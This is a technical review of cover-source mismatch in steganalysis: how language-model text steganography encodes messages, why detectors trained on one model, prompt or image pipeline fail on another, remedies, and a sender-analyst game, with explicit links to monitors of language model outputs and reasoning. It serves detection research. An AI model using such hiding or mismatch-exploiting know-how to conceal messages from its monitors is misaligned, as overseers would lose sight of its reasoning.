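# Cover-source mismatch in text steganalysis across models and domains

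## Covers, hidden messages and what a mismatch is

Steganography hides a message inside something ordinary, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, so that an onlooker does not suspect a message exists. Encryption scrambles a message but leaves the scrambled version in plain view. Steganalysis is the detection of hidden messages, and a program that does it is called a detector. A text or image without a hidden message is called a cover, and a text with one is called a stego text.

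Researchers usually explain the contest between hiding and detecting messages with a story that Simmons published in 1984. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, and the warden, Eve, reads every letter they exchange. Eve can stop them without deciphering anything if she notices that letters with a hidden message differ from ordinary ones. She can learn what ordinary letters look like only from letters she has already seen, so if Alice changes her pen or her subject, Eve may mistake the change for a hidden message.

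Eve faces what steganalysts call cover-source mismatch when her detector has learned what ordinary covers look like from one source and is then used on another. In text, the new source may be a different language model, kind of prompt or topic. The problem has long been known in image steganalysis. It now also applies to monitors, the systems that check a language model's outputs, reasoning or activations for unwanted behaviour, because the models they check change every few months.

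Most modern text detectors are classifiers. In *State-of-the-art Advances of Deep-learning Linguistic Steganalysis Research*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual way to build one, which is to collect a set of covers and a set of stego texts, turn each text into numbers, and train a neural network to output the probability that a text belongs to the second set. The network will use any difference that separates the two sets, whether or not it comes from the hidden message. Wang and colleagues also found that nearly ninety percent of the work they reviewed took its raw data from the same three collections of tweets, movie reviews and news, so most of this research covers a narrow range of ordinary text.

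### How generated text carries a message

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. The computer then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. In honest sampling, this draw uses only ordinary randomness.

Steganography replaces the randomness in sampling with the sender's secret, which is usually encrypted first so that it looks like random bits. An encoding scheme is a rule that uses those bits to choose each token. A receiver with the same model, prompt and rule can recompute the probabilities at every step, see which token was chosen, and recover the bits. Older methods edited an existing text, for instance by swapping synonyms. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic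 Steganography* that generation doesn't need one. The "cover" is then a text that ordinary sampling could have produced, and Eve has no original for comparison.

Dai and Cai (2019) observed in *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text* that an encoding scheme in effect creates a new language model, because it draws tokens with its own probabilities. How much these differ from the original model's probabilities depends on the scheme. A few families of schemes recur in detection experiments.

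Huffman coding assigns shorter bit strings to more likely tokens. Because the secret bits are random, a token with an r-bit string is chosen with probability 1/2^r, whatever probability the model gave it. This rounds the model's probabilities to halves, quarters, eighths and so on. The distortion is greatest when the model is nearly certain of the next token. For example, the next word after "It is on top" is almost always "of", but a Huffman code can't give any token a probability above one half.

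Arithmetic coding treats the secret as a point on a line and gives each token a segment proportional to its probability. This follows the model's probabilities much more closely, though not exactly. Yan and Murawaki (2026) give an example from a closely related method in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*. A 16-bit secret has 65,536 possible values, and a token with probability 0.65 receives 42,599 of them, a share of about 0.65001. The error is tiny at the first token and grows as the segments get shorter.

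Adaptive dynamic grouping (ADG) sorts tokens into groups of nearly equal total probability. The secret message determines the group, and a token is then drawn at random from it. *Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the scheme and proved that it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when the groups are exactly equal, though real vocabularies seldom divide that evenly.

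The remaining schemes aim to preserve the model's distribution. Meteor builds on arithmetic coding and adds cryptographic guarantees. iMEC ties secrets to tokens through a coupling, a joint distribution that leaves each side's own probabilities unchanged. In *Discop* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the message determines which of several copies of the model's distribution the sender samples from. Yan and colleagues list iMEC and Discop as leaving the distribution unchanged, and Meteor and ADG as falling short of that.

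### Security relative to a cover

The standard measure of how well a scheme hides compares two probability distributions, one for covers and one for stego texts. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(A‖B) = Σ A(x) · log( A(x) / B(x) )

The sum runs over everything that could appear. The result is zero when A and B are identical and grows as they become more different. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Suppose Eve knows both distributions and scores each observation by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under A to its probability under B. If A is the true source, KL(A‖B) is the average evidence she gains from each observation. This evidence adds up, so in a long text even a small divergence can be enough for her to tell which distribution the text came from.

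Christian Cachin proposed the definition of security in 1998. As *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) states it, a system is ε-secure against an eavesdropper who only watches if the divergence between covers and stego texts is less than ε, and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2023) showed that a procedure is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. Cryptographers also use a weaker standard, under which no efficient program can tell covers from stego texts with more than a negligible advantage.

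All of these definitions are relative to a cover distribution that somebody has to choose, and the text literature makes the choice in two ways. One takes human writing as the cover. Stego text then differs from covers for two reasons, since the model does not write quite as people do and the encoding does not sample quite as the model does. Dai and Cai set this out as an inequality. Let d be the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event:

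d(channel, stego) ≤ d(channel, model) + d(model, stego)

The first term on the right is the gap between the text normally sent over the channel and the model's text. The second is the gap that the encoding adds. Scheme designers work almost entirely on the second. *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography* (2024) drops the first term by assuming that the language model describes covers well enough, which it calls a strong assumption.

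The other choice is to take the model's own unmodified output as the cover. Yan and Murawaki's goal, for example, is stego text that is indistinguishable from random sampling. The first term disappears by definition, and a scheme such as Discop can reach zero. Discop's guarantee then applies only to comparisons with unmodified samples from the same model, under the same prompt and settings. It doesn't protect against an Eve who expects human letters and may find any machine-written letter odd. When an experiment pairs human covers with generated stego texts, it is therefore unclear which of the two gaps the detector has found.

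The encoding gap can be very small. Zhang and colleagues measured it for several schemes using a recurrent neural network they trained on movie reviews. The divergence between the model's probabilities and the scheme's was 0.658 for Huffman coding over the 32 most likely tokens, 0.205 for arithmetic coding over the 300 most likely, and 0.033 for ADG. Better schemes therefore weaken the signal from the message but do not reduce the differences between clean sources.

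### One step of text, worked through

A toy case with a vocabulary of three tokens shows what follows. Let a model give the tokens the probabilities Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Huffman coding assigns the first token one bit and the other two tokens two bits each, so stego text follows S = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The divergence KL(S‖Q) is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.3) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.2) ≈ 0 − 0.046 + 0.056 ≈ 0.010 nats.

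Cachin's definition puts the cover first, but here KL(Q‖S) also comes to 0.010, so the order hardly matters.

A second model, which also hides nothing, gives the same three tokens the probabilities P = (0.45, 0.25, 0.30). Its divergence from the first model, KL(P‖Q), is about 0.029 nats. By this measure, swapping one clean model for another changes the token probabilities nearly three times as much as hiding the message did. By total variation distance, it changes them twice as much, 0.10 against 0.05.

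The direction of a mismatch matters as well as its size. The best detector for telling S from Q scores each token by ln(S/Q), which is zero for the first token, −0.182 for the second and +0.223 for the third. A positive total points to a hidden message. The average score per token depends on the source as follows.

| Text | Token probabilities | Average score per token |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, first model | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | −0.010 |
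| Stego, Huffman coding | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | +0.010 |
| Clean, second model | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 | +0.021 |
| Clean, first model at temperature 0.7 | 0.57, 0.28, 0.15 | −0.016 |

The detector works on its home source, given enough tokens. On the second model, it flags clean text, and does so more confidently than it flags real stego text. Huffman coding on the second model also yields (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), because the two less likely tokens again get two bits each. The detector will therefore tend to rank the second model's clean texts above its stego texts, and moving the alarm threshold cannot correct that order. AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random stego text above a random cover, falls below 0.5, the value for guessing.

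The last row shows a change in temperature, a sampling setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 shifts Q by about 0.012 nats, slightly more than the message does. The detector still works despite this change of source, because the clean text moves further to the clean side.

The example was chosen for simplicity, and its proportions don't estimate real ones. Dai and Cai computed the Huffman divergence at 2,000 steps of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found a mean of 0.12 bits, or about 0.083 nats. This mean is eight times the toy value, and a cluster of steps came near the maximum of one bit. A crude scheme on a real model can therefore leave a strong trace. ADG leaves no trace on the toy model because it puts the first token in one group and the other two in a second, and each group's probability is exactly one half.

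### The vocabulary of mismatch

Image analysts encountered cover-source mismatch long before anyone hid messages with language models, and their definitions are the clearest. Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne (2024) reviewed some twenty years of this work in *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis* and clarified its terms. They define a cover source as the whole procedure that produces covers, which comprises every step of acquiring and processing an object, the order of the steps, and their settings. For a photograph, this procedure runs from the camera to the final compression.

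A generated text has a source in the same sense, made up of the model (including its version and any fine-tuning), the prompt, the sampling settings such as temperature, the topic, and the length of the text. Each of these alters the token probabilities or the mix of texts that a detector sees. For human writing, the source is the population of writers and the place where they publish. *REED* (Lei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabulary, topic, length and style among the things that vary between text domains. In its covers, tweets averaged 8 words, and sentences from news and movie reviews averaged about 19. A detector can pick up this difference in length before it learns anything about word choice.

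Mallet and colleagues define cover-source mismatch as the discrepancy between the distributions that two cover sources produce. They call the resulting loss of detector performance the cover-source mismatch *problem*. Earlier papers used one term for both. The toy example shows why the distinction is useful, since the change of temperature was a mismatch that caused no problem. Mallet and colleagues describe two detectors that separate covers from stego objects equally well on their home source. On a second source, one still works and the other fails. On a third, more distant source, both raise false alarms on clean objects. The damage therefore depends on the detector as well as on the sources.

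Stego-scheme mismatch occurs when the sender's encoding scheme or the number of bits embedded differs from that in the detector's training data, though the covers may come from the right source. Mallet and colleagues treat it as separate from cover-source mismatch because a sender chooses a source and a scheme independently. However, the two have similar symptoms, and a field test can easily contain both. If a detector is trained on Huffman coding with one model and used on ADG with another, both the source and the scheme have changed, and a single error figure cannot show how much each contributed.

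One account of image steganography treats embedding as a shift of the covers, with its direction set by the scheme and its distance by the density of the message. In text, a denser message does not always produce a larger shift. When Zhang and colleagues tested movie reviews, Huffman coding over two candidate tokens hid 1 bit per word at a divergence of 1.961, while coding over 32 candidates hid 3.7 bits at only 0.658, because a wider choice of tokens let the scheme stay closer to the model. In results that Wang and colleagues collected, one recurrent-network detector's accuracy on movie reviews fell from 94.7% to 91.7% as Huffman messages grew from 1 to 3 bits per word. Against an older scheme that splits the vocabulary into random bins, the same detector's accuracy rose from 91.0% to 97.3%. Hiding more bits can therefore make text easier or harder to detect, and a detector's accuracy at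 one density is a poor guide to its accuracy at another.

### Measuring the damage

An error rate on a new source means little by itself, since some sources are hard for every detector. Mallet and colleagues therefore start from intrinsic difficulty, the error rate of a detector that trains and tests on the same source. Intrinsic difficulty varies between text sources, as it does between image sources. The recurrent-network detector in the review by Wang and colleagues, trained and tested on the same source, was wrong on 9.6% of tweets and 5.3% of movie reviews at one Huffman-coded bit per word.

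Write ε(X,Y) for the error rate after training on source X and testing on source Y. When the two sources differ, this number is the source inconsistency. Regret is the part of it that the mismatch adds:

regret = ε(X,Y) − ε(Y,Y)

Regret is the error on the test source after training on another source, minus the test source's intrinsic difficulty, ε(Y,Y). Relative regret divides this difference by ε(Y,Y) so that easy and hard sources can be compared. Mallet and colleagues illustrate the terms with invented error rates for two sources.

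| | Tested on X | Tested on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on X | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Trained on Y | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Mismatch adds more error in the move from Y to X, even though the move from X to Y has the higher total error (0.38 against 0.33). A detector trained on Y already has an error of 0.35 on Y, so the regret of moving from X to Y is 0.38 − 0.35 = 0.03. A detector trained on X has an error of only 0.20 on X, so the regret of moving from Y to X is 0.33 − 0.20 = 0.13. Relative regret, which divides regret by the intrinsic difficulty of the target, is about 9% for Y and 65% for X.

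Mismatch is therefore asymmetric, because training on X and testing on Y can reduce detection accuracy far less than the reverse. No symmetric measure of distance between two sources can predict the loss in both directions. KL divergence is asymmetric, but it becomes infinite when the first source produces text that the second never does.

Comparing a detector's error on another source with its error on its own training source gives a different result. The error of the detector trained on X rises by 0.18, from 0.20 on X to 0.38 on Y, and most of that rise reflects the difficulty of Y. The error of the detector trained on Y falls from 0.35 on Y to 0.33 on X, although it does much worse on X than the detector trained there. Mallet and colleagues call this change in a detector's error the cover-source generalization error. It measures how one detector's performance changes between sources, whereas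 regret measures how much performance on a given test source is lost when the training data come from another source.

Regret also has limits. It depends on the detector and on what counts as an error. Image analysts often report the average of the missed-message and false-alarm rates, which assumes that half of all objects carry a message. A detector in daily use sees mostly clean text, so its false-positive rate, the share of clean texts that it flags, can matter far more than that average suggests. Measuring regret also requires a second detector with labelled covers and stego texts from the test source, which laboratories have but Eve usually does not. Mallet and colleagues note that an analyst in the field can at best estimate a sender's cover source from whatever objects the sender provides.

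## Image steganalysis: the BOSS contest, the causes and the remedies

Image analysts noticed in the 2000s that a detector could do well on one collection of pictures and badly on another, but the problem became hard to ignore only with the BOSS (Break Our Steganographic System) contest, which ran from September 2010 to January 2011. *Break Our Steganographic System*, by the organisers Bas, Filler and Pevný (2011), describes it as the first international challenge on steganalysis. Competitors received 1,000 test images and had to identify which ones carried a message hidden with HUGO, the organisers' own embedding program. *Steganalysis with cover-source mismatch and a small learning database* (Pasquet, Bringay and Chaumont, 2014) reports that they had 18,000 training images from seven cameras, in pairs of a cover and its stego version.

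The organisers had made the training images by running raw files, which hold the unprocessed readings of a camera's sensor, through a single script. In the test set they included some JPEG files straight from a camera. Mallet and colleagues report that every competitor did much worse on these. Pasquet and colleagues stress that the training set had no images from that camera. Giboulot, Bas and colleagues add, in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis* (2022), that these images, unlike the rest, had gone through JPEG compression twice. BOSS therefore changed the camera, the processing and the compression at once, and nobody could tell from the scores which change had lowered them.

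Some competitors tried a workaround called "training on a contaminated database". They denoised the test images and added the results to their training set, as Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2019) describe in *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis*. Denoising was meant to remove most of a faint message and leave something close to a cover from the right source. The method only works if the analyst has the suspect images before training starts, and later experiments showed that denoising is itself one of the processing steps that change a source most.

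The contest images became a standard collection, BOSSbase, which led to a less obvious form of the same problem. *Toss that BOSSbase, Alice!* (2016) compared four modern hiding schemes on BOSSbase and two other versions of it, and found that the ranking of the schemes changed with the version. A scheme tuned on one collection may suit only that collection.

The organisers of the next big contest, ALASKA, wanted more variety. *The ALASKA Steganalysis Challenge* (Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas, 2019) describes it as a first step towards steganalysis "into the wild". The contest's image base eventually covered 479 cameras and a very wide range of sensitivity settings. Deep neural networks did extremely well in ALASKA and its 2020 successor, with few false alarms, and one could have concluded that mismatch no longer mattered.

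### Changing one step at a time

A photograph goes through many steps before anyone hides a message in it. The sensor records light at a chosen sensitivity (the ISO setting), and higher settings give noisier pictures. Software then fills in the missing colour values (demosaicking), corrects the colours, and perhaps sharpens, denoises or resizes the picture. JPEG compression usually comes last. To find out which steps matter, researchers changed one step, kept the others fixed, and compared detection errors.

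Giboulot, Cogranne and Bas began this work in *Steganalysis into the Wild* (2018) with a practical test of what defines a source. They assumed that two sets of covers from the same source should give comparable detection results, so any step that makes the results differ must be part of the source's definition. The software pipeline and the JPEG quantization tables, which set how coarsely compression rounds the image data, could change performance dramatically. The sensor model and ISO setting had only a minor impact.

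Two years later, *Effects and Solutions of Cover-Source Mismatch in Image Steganalysis* (Giboulot, Cogranne and colleagues, 2020) reported a larger effect from the camera. Changing the capturing device raised the error rate from 15% to the level of random guessing. ISO had a moderate effect, while aperture and exposure time had little. The team also developed the same raw files with three programs, using only the simplest operations in each. The correlation between two of the coefficients in which JPEG stores an image was almost opposite from one program to another.

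Mallet and colleagues pooled the results of five such studies. They converted each result into relative regret, the extra error from mismatch divided by the error of a matched detector, and sorted the causes into six categories: content, device, colour, filtering, resizing and JPEG. JPEG compression had the largest effect by a clear margin, and later steps in the pipeline generally mattered more, probably because the sender embeds after the last step, so that step directly affects the values the message alters. The middle of the ranking is only approximate. Colour processing, for instance, scores high largely because one study of it had very low error rates, and a small denominator inflates relative regret.

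### Deep detectors

All of this early work used detectors that computed thousands of hand-designed statistics and fed them to a simple classifier. In 2022, Giboulot and colleagues asked whether deep networks had really overcome mismatch, as the ALASKA results suggested. They took EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, and retrained it as a detector on one source after another. Each source had 10,000 covers and 10,000 stego versions made with J-UNIWARD, then the leading scheme for JPEG images. They reported the usual average of the false-alarm and missed-message rates, using the alarm threshold that gave the lowest average on the test images. In practice, an analyst has no labelled test images for choosing that threshold, so these error rates are somewhat optimistic.

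| What differed between training and testing | What stayed fixed | Largest regret after training on one source | Largest regret after training on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and ISO | Pipeline | 27.9 points | 3.6 points |
| ISO | Camera, scenes, pipeline | 9.7 points | 5.0 points |
| Pipeline | Camera, ISO, scenes | 48.5 points | 6.0 points |
| Smooth or textured content | Camera, pipeline | about 13 points | not tested |

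The pipeline row leaves out detectors trained on very aggressively sharpened images. These produced regrets of up to 49.7 points, but on several cameras the network had failed to learn that source, so those figures reflect more than mismatch. Among the remaining detectors, one trained on heavily denoised images from a Canon camera misclassified only 0.1% of images from its own source. It misclassified half of the images from the same camera, with the same scenes and ISO, when they were processed with a different demosaicking program and no denoising. A detector trained on those images misclassified 1.5% of them.

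The size of the loss also depended on the camera. For a high-quality Nikon at low ISO, which produces almost noise-free images, no change of pipeline caused a loss of more than 21 points. Messages were easier to detect in the Nikon images than in those from the other four cameras, with an error of 1.6%, and detectors trained on other cameras worked fairly well on them. But the detector trained on the Nikon images performed very badly on the other cameras, with regrets between 16 and 28 points. Choosing the training source with the best matched score can therefore produce the worst detector for other sources.

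Image content had a smaller effect, which also depended on the direction of the mismatch. Among denoised images, training on textured pictures and testing on smooth ones worsened detection by 1.3 points, while the reverse worsened it by 12.5. Mallet and colleagues report that earlier studies found the same pattern, in which textured images are harder to learn from but detectors trained on them transfer better to other images.

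Training on the mixture worked very well throughout. The mixture was no larger than the single-source sets and contained equal shares of every source in the experiment. Because this included every test source, the last column shows that one network can handle several known sources, but not how well it would handle an unseen one.

### Why a weak signal makes it worse

Every field that uses machine learning has trouble when training data and real data differ. A program that recognises dogs may do somewhat worse on pictures from a new camera, but the dog is still by far the strongest pattern in the picture. By contrast, a hidden message makes very small changes to numbers that are already noisy, while sharpening or compression changes the noise everywhere. *Steganalysis into the Wild* attributes the drastic drop in steganalysis performance under mismatch to this weak signal. Mallet and colleagues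 describe the problem geometrically, with a message moving an image a short way and a change of source often moving it much further.

Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2022) provide a stark example in *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis*. Two sources differed only in whether the software denoised the images, and a simple linear detector produced these error rates:

| | Tested without denoising | Tested with maximum denoising |
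|---|---|---|
| Trained without denoising | 5% | 77% |
| Trained with maximum denoising | 48% | 0.18% |

The messages were very dense and the subjects of the photographs did not change, so neither a weak signal nor different subject matter explains the 77% error. Random guessing would give an error of 50%, so the detector was still responding to something systematic, but most of its classifications were reversed. The same thing happened in the toy example with three tokens, where clean text from a second model scored higher than real stego text.

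### One detector for each source

An analyst who knows the sender's source and can produce images from it can train a detector on those images. Mallet and colleagues call this the clairvoyant scenario and use it as the baseline for the three main remedies. The atomistic approach trains a separate detector for each source and chooses between them. The holistic approach trains one detector on many sources. Domain adaptation starts with a detector trained on a single labelled source and adjusts it to the new source using unlabelled images.

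Mallet and colleagues pooled eight studies and found that holistic training had the lowest relative regrets, followed by the atomistic approach and then domain adaptation. Most of the atomistic results were at or below 1, meaning that mismatch at most doubled the matched error. Some holistic and adaptation results were negative because a few studies reported lower errors with a mismatch than without one. The studies used different sources, schemes and detectors, so this ranking is only a rough guide. When all the possible sources are known in advance, however, the atomistic approach beats the holistic one.

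An atomistic system uses a selector to pick the source that a suspect image most resembles, then passes the image to the detector for that source. Building one requires labelled covers and stego images from every candidate source, and a selector that still works when an image contains a hidden message. In *Facing the Cover-Source Mismatch on JPHide using Training-Set Design*, Borghys, Bas and Bruyninckx (2018) trained a classifier to recognise the processing pipeline and found that embedding a message did not affect this classifier. Their system outperformed detectors trained on a mixture of sources and came close to a detector trained on the correct source.

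Training separate detectors for different kinds of images does not require knowing each image's source. Pasquet and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 150,000 images into clusters with similar statistics, which they called islets, and trained one detector per cluster. Accuracy rose from 95.4% with a single detector to 96.1% with six clusters, then fell to 95.7% with seven, when each detector had only about 21,000 images to learn from. Adding clusters makes each one more uniform but shrinks the training sets, and the best balance here improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

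The obvious weakness is that the selector will send an image from an unlisted source to one of the existing detectors, which will be mismatched. The selector also sometimes chooses the wrong detector for a listed source, which causes further errors. The list can't cover every source because the steps of image production combine in too many ways, and each combination needs its own detector.

### One detector for many sources

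Holistic training trains a detector on a wide variety of sources instead of trying to identify the source. The hope is that the detector will rely on traces of the message that survive a change of source. In 2012 Lubenko and Ker took this further and proposed training on millions of images. They used a simple, fast classifier because the stronger ones of the time were too slow for that much data.

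Pasquet and colleagues doubted that training a detector required millions of images. They downloaded a million pictures from the photo-sharing site TwitPic, hid messages in them with HUGO, and tested on pictures downloaded from the same site on a different date. The fast classifier reached 93% accuracy after about seven million training examples. A classifier that discarded unhelpful image statistics reached 95% with about 50,000. A third, without that selection, reached 84% with 50,000 images but fell to 50%, the same as guessing, with 150,000. More varied training data can therefore make a detector useless if it isn't designed to handle the variety. The test was probably easier than BOSS, though, because both sets of pictures came from one website.

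Detector architecture also seems to explain part of the difference between old and new results. Giboulot and colleagues found that older detectors needed many more samples for holistic training than for the atomistic approach, but their 2022 network needed a mixture no larger than a single source's training set.

Even a good architecture leaves open which sources to put in the mixture. Abecidan and colleagues turned this into a covering problem. They took 1,115 raw images from one camera model and developed them in 243 ways, by combining five operations at three settings each. They trained a linear detector on each of the 243 sources, tested it on all the others, and recorded the regret for every pair. After that the selection is straightforward:

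1. Choose the largest regret to tolerate, for example 10 points.
2. For each source, list all the sources on which its detector stays within that limit.
3. Pick the source with the longest list and cross off everything on it.
4. Repeat with what remains until no source is left.

This greedy procedure only approximates the smallest selection, which is computationally hard to find. It selected five sources with a limit of 10 points and 26 with a limit of 2 points. Two of the five covered 94% of the pipelines. The most useful one, which alone covered about two thirds, removed the sensor noise and then added artificial noise. Few photographers would choose that combination, so a training source can generalise well without looking typical.

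Abecidan and colleagues then dropped the chosen sources that covered fewer than ten others, fine-tuned a modern deep detector on the rest, and tested it on outside collections, including one of Flickr photographs with unknown processing. Some of the regrets, in percentage points, follow.

| Training set | ALASKA | BOSS and BOWS2 | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 243 pipelines, 64,000 images | 3 | 6 | 18 |
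| Chosen with a 4-point limit, 18,000 images | 2 | 9 | 15 |
| Chosen with an 8-point limit, 11,000 images | 5 | 13 | 10 |
| Random pipelines, as many as in the 8-point selection | 5 | 7 | 17 |

On Flickr, a detector trained on 11,000 images from well-chosen sources did better than one trained on 64,000 images from all the sources. On BOSS and on BOWS2, an older collection of similar pictures, the same selection did worse than a random one. Abecidan and colleagues attribute this partly to their starting images, which all had a high ISO setting, whereas most pictures in those collections have a low one. The results also don't improve steadily as the limit gets tighter: limits of 2 and 6 points both gave a regret of 18 on Flickr. An analyst could not have known beforehand that 8 was the right limit. Even a regret of 10 meant an error of about 34%, against 24% for a detector trained on Flickr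 itself.

### Adjusting to the images at hand

Domain adaptation requires a batch of suspect images, but the analyst doesn't have to know which ones carry messages. The analyst transforms the image statistics so that the training source and the new source overlap, while trying to keep cover and stego images apart. The simplest version matches averages and spreads. More elaborate versions match clusters or geometric shapes, or train the detector on its own predicted labels for the new images. Researchers have favoured this family of methods in recent years, although it ranked third in the pooled results.

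An invented example shows how the simplest version works and how it fails. Suppose a statistic is 0 for covers and 1 for stego images in the training source, but 5 and 6 in the new source. If half of the images in each source carry messages, the averages are 0.5 and 5.5. Subtracting each source's own average puts all covers at −0.5 and all stego images at +0.5, so the detector works again. But if none of the new images carries a message, their average is 5, and subtracting it puts them all at 0, exactly on the alarm threshold. With a little noise, the detector will falsely flag about half of them.

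More sophisticated alignment doesn't fully avoid this problem, because the analyst lacks labels for the new source. Mallet and colleagues add that existing methods match only certain properties of the two sources, and the mismatch may lie in others. They also note that the statistics that change when a message is embedded also change with the source, so an adjustment that removes one effect may weaken the other.

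Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2023) went at the problem from the other end in *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis*, and adapted the training set to the target. They represented every image by 8,000 statistics. Images from one source do not spread in all 8,000 directions, so a flat subspace of much lower dimension captures nearly all their variation. The method compares the subspaces of a candidate training source and the target through the angles θᵢ between them:

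distance = Σ sin²(θᵢ) / min(N, K)

N and K are the dimensions of the two subspaces. The distance is 0 when the subspaces coincide and 1 when they are at right angles. Embedding a message barely rotates the subspace, so the distance depends little on how many of the suspect images contain a message, which avoids the problem in the invented example. Unlike regret, the distance is symmetric, but here it only has to rank possible training sources for one fixed target.

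The test used 1,000 pipelines, which combined ten settings each of denoising, downsampling and sharpening. When half of the target images carried messages, picking the source at the smallest distance left 2% of targets with a regret above 5 points, compared with 8.7% for an atomistic selector and 20% for comparing the averages of the statistics. Abecidan and colleagues also used an optimisation program to redevelop raw images repeatedly until the distance to the target was small. In 30,000 difficult cases, regret started above 20 points, and it fell to 5 or below in 88% of them.

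These are the best figures for any of the remedies here, partly because the conditions were favourable. All the suspect images had to come from the same pipeline, one of the thousand the researchers had built. The detectors were linear. The analyst also needed a fair number of images. With 100 in the target set, 4.6% of regrets were above 5 points, but with only 10 the share was 24%, and it reached 45% when the batch contained only covers. For text, the equivalent of redeveloping raw images would be to generate new covers with other prompts and settings, which requires access to a suitable model.

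Even without a remedy, an analyst may be able to tell when the detector has gone wrong. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías train a normal detector, then hide a random message in every training image, clean or stego, and train a second detector to distinguish images with one message from those with two. They also hide a random message in each suspect image. The second detector should find one message in the altered image if the normal detector classified the original as clean, and two if it classified it as stego. The two detectors contradicted each other clearly more often when training and test images came from different collections.

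The method requires knowledge of the embedding scheme and the rough density of the message, and it misses any image on which both detectors make matching mistakes. It also requires embedding a message in an existing image. Generated stego text has no direct equivalent, because a generative scheme writes a new text and cannot add a second message to an existing one.

### The sender's side of the game

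The sender chooses the source of the cover images, so a mismatch can be deliberate. A sender who suspects that the analyst trained on one kind of image can use another kind. If clean images of that kind set off too many false alarms, the analyst has to raise the alarm threshold and then misses real messages. Mallet and colleagues compare this to a modified game of rock-paper-scissors in which the analyst wins when the two choices match and the sender wins otherwise. Giboulot, Pevný and Ker formalised the game in 2023.

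In the denoising experiment, suppose the analyst can train on only one of the two sources, while the sender can use either and wants the detector's error rate to be as high as possible. If the analyst always trains on images without denoising, the sender denoises and the error is 77%. If the analyst always trains on denoised images, the sender leaves the noise in and the error is 48%. The analyst does best by choosing at random, training on images without denoising about 40% of the time. The error is then roughly 31% whatever the sender does, compared with 5% or less for a detector trained on the same source the sender uses.

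Training on both sources would presumably remove most of this advantage. The sender would then look for a third source, so an analyst building a broad training set has to guess which sources the sender can still find. Intrinsic difficulty also matters, because a source that is hard even for a matched detector may suit the sender without any mismatch. In practice, neither player knows the other's choice, and researchers have tested the game only in very constrained settings. The game still shows a limit of ordinary benchmarks, because an average over sources is a poor measure of how a detector will perform against a sender who uses the source it handles worst.

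### The problem in 2026

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested current detectors in *Stego Battlefield*, a benchmark of twelve neural-network methods for hiding whole images or written instructions in pictures. They trained eight detectors and reported F1 scores, which combine the share of stego images a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and a score near 0 means the detector found almost none of the stego images.

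Detection was close to solved when the training and test data matched. The two best detectors, StegNet and SiaStegNet, averaged above 0.98 against hidden images and about 0.97 against hidden text, even for hiding methods whose output looks practically identical to the cover. The hidden content was also large by the standards of earlier work, so a weak signal cannot fully explain the results that follow.

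In the cross-dataset tests, Sun and colleagues kept the hiding method the same and changed the cover collection, either from ALASKA to DIV2K, a set of high-quality photographs, or the reverse. Against the hiding method DS, StegNet's score fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when it moved from ALASKA to DIV2K. Against HiNet, StegNet did poorly in the opposite direction, scoring 0.24 on ALASKA after training on DIV2K. In that same direction, SiaStegNet fell from 0.98 to 0.03 against CLPSTNet, which hides text. Most of the neural-network detectors could still easily detect PRIS and CRoSS in both directions. CRoSS generates a new picture instead of making small changes to the old one, which leaves traces that are easy to detect in any collection.

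The F1 scores near zero don't necessarily show a worse failure than the deep-detector results of 2022, because the two use different measures. F1 depends on a threshold, so a detector whose scores have all shifted towards "clean" can get an F1 near 0 while still ranking stego images above covers. Sun and colleagues also hid the messages with neural networks trained on each collection, so a change of collection may have altered the traces of the message as well as the covers.

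The cross-method tests measure stego-scheme mismatch by testing detectors on hiding methods absent from their training data, with the type of hidden content unchanged. StegNet, trained on StegFormer, scored 0.98 on that method, 0.06 on DeepMIH and 0.01 on both DS and CRoSS. Among the text-hiding methods, SiaStegNet fell from 0.98 on HiDDeN to 0.03 on CLPSTNet and 0.00 on the other three. Detectors did transfer between some pairs of methods that leave similar traces. XuNet, trained on CRoSS, scored between 0.86 and 0.88 on three other methods, but when trained on DS it scored only 0.08 on CRoSS. Detectors trained on hidden images and tested on hidden text, or the reverse, averaged between 0.10 and 0.30.

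The analyst lacks training images that resemble the sender's, and more computing power would not have helped much. The detectors took at most half an hour to train and about a thousandth of a second to check an image, whereas the most computationally demanding hiding method needed 153 hours of training. The hiding methods had no comparable problem with unfamiliar images. DeepMIH, the strongest of those that hide images, worked almost as well on covers from a collection it had not been trained on.

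## Language models as detectors across three corpora and three encodings

Text detectors also perform worse when the source changes. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this on detectors built from large language models in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*. They fine-tuned two models of about seven billion parameters, Llama-7B and Bloomz-7B1, and tested how well each transferred between encoding schemes and between kinds of text. The stego texts came from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and both detectors are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

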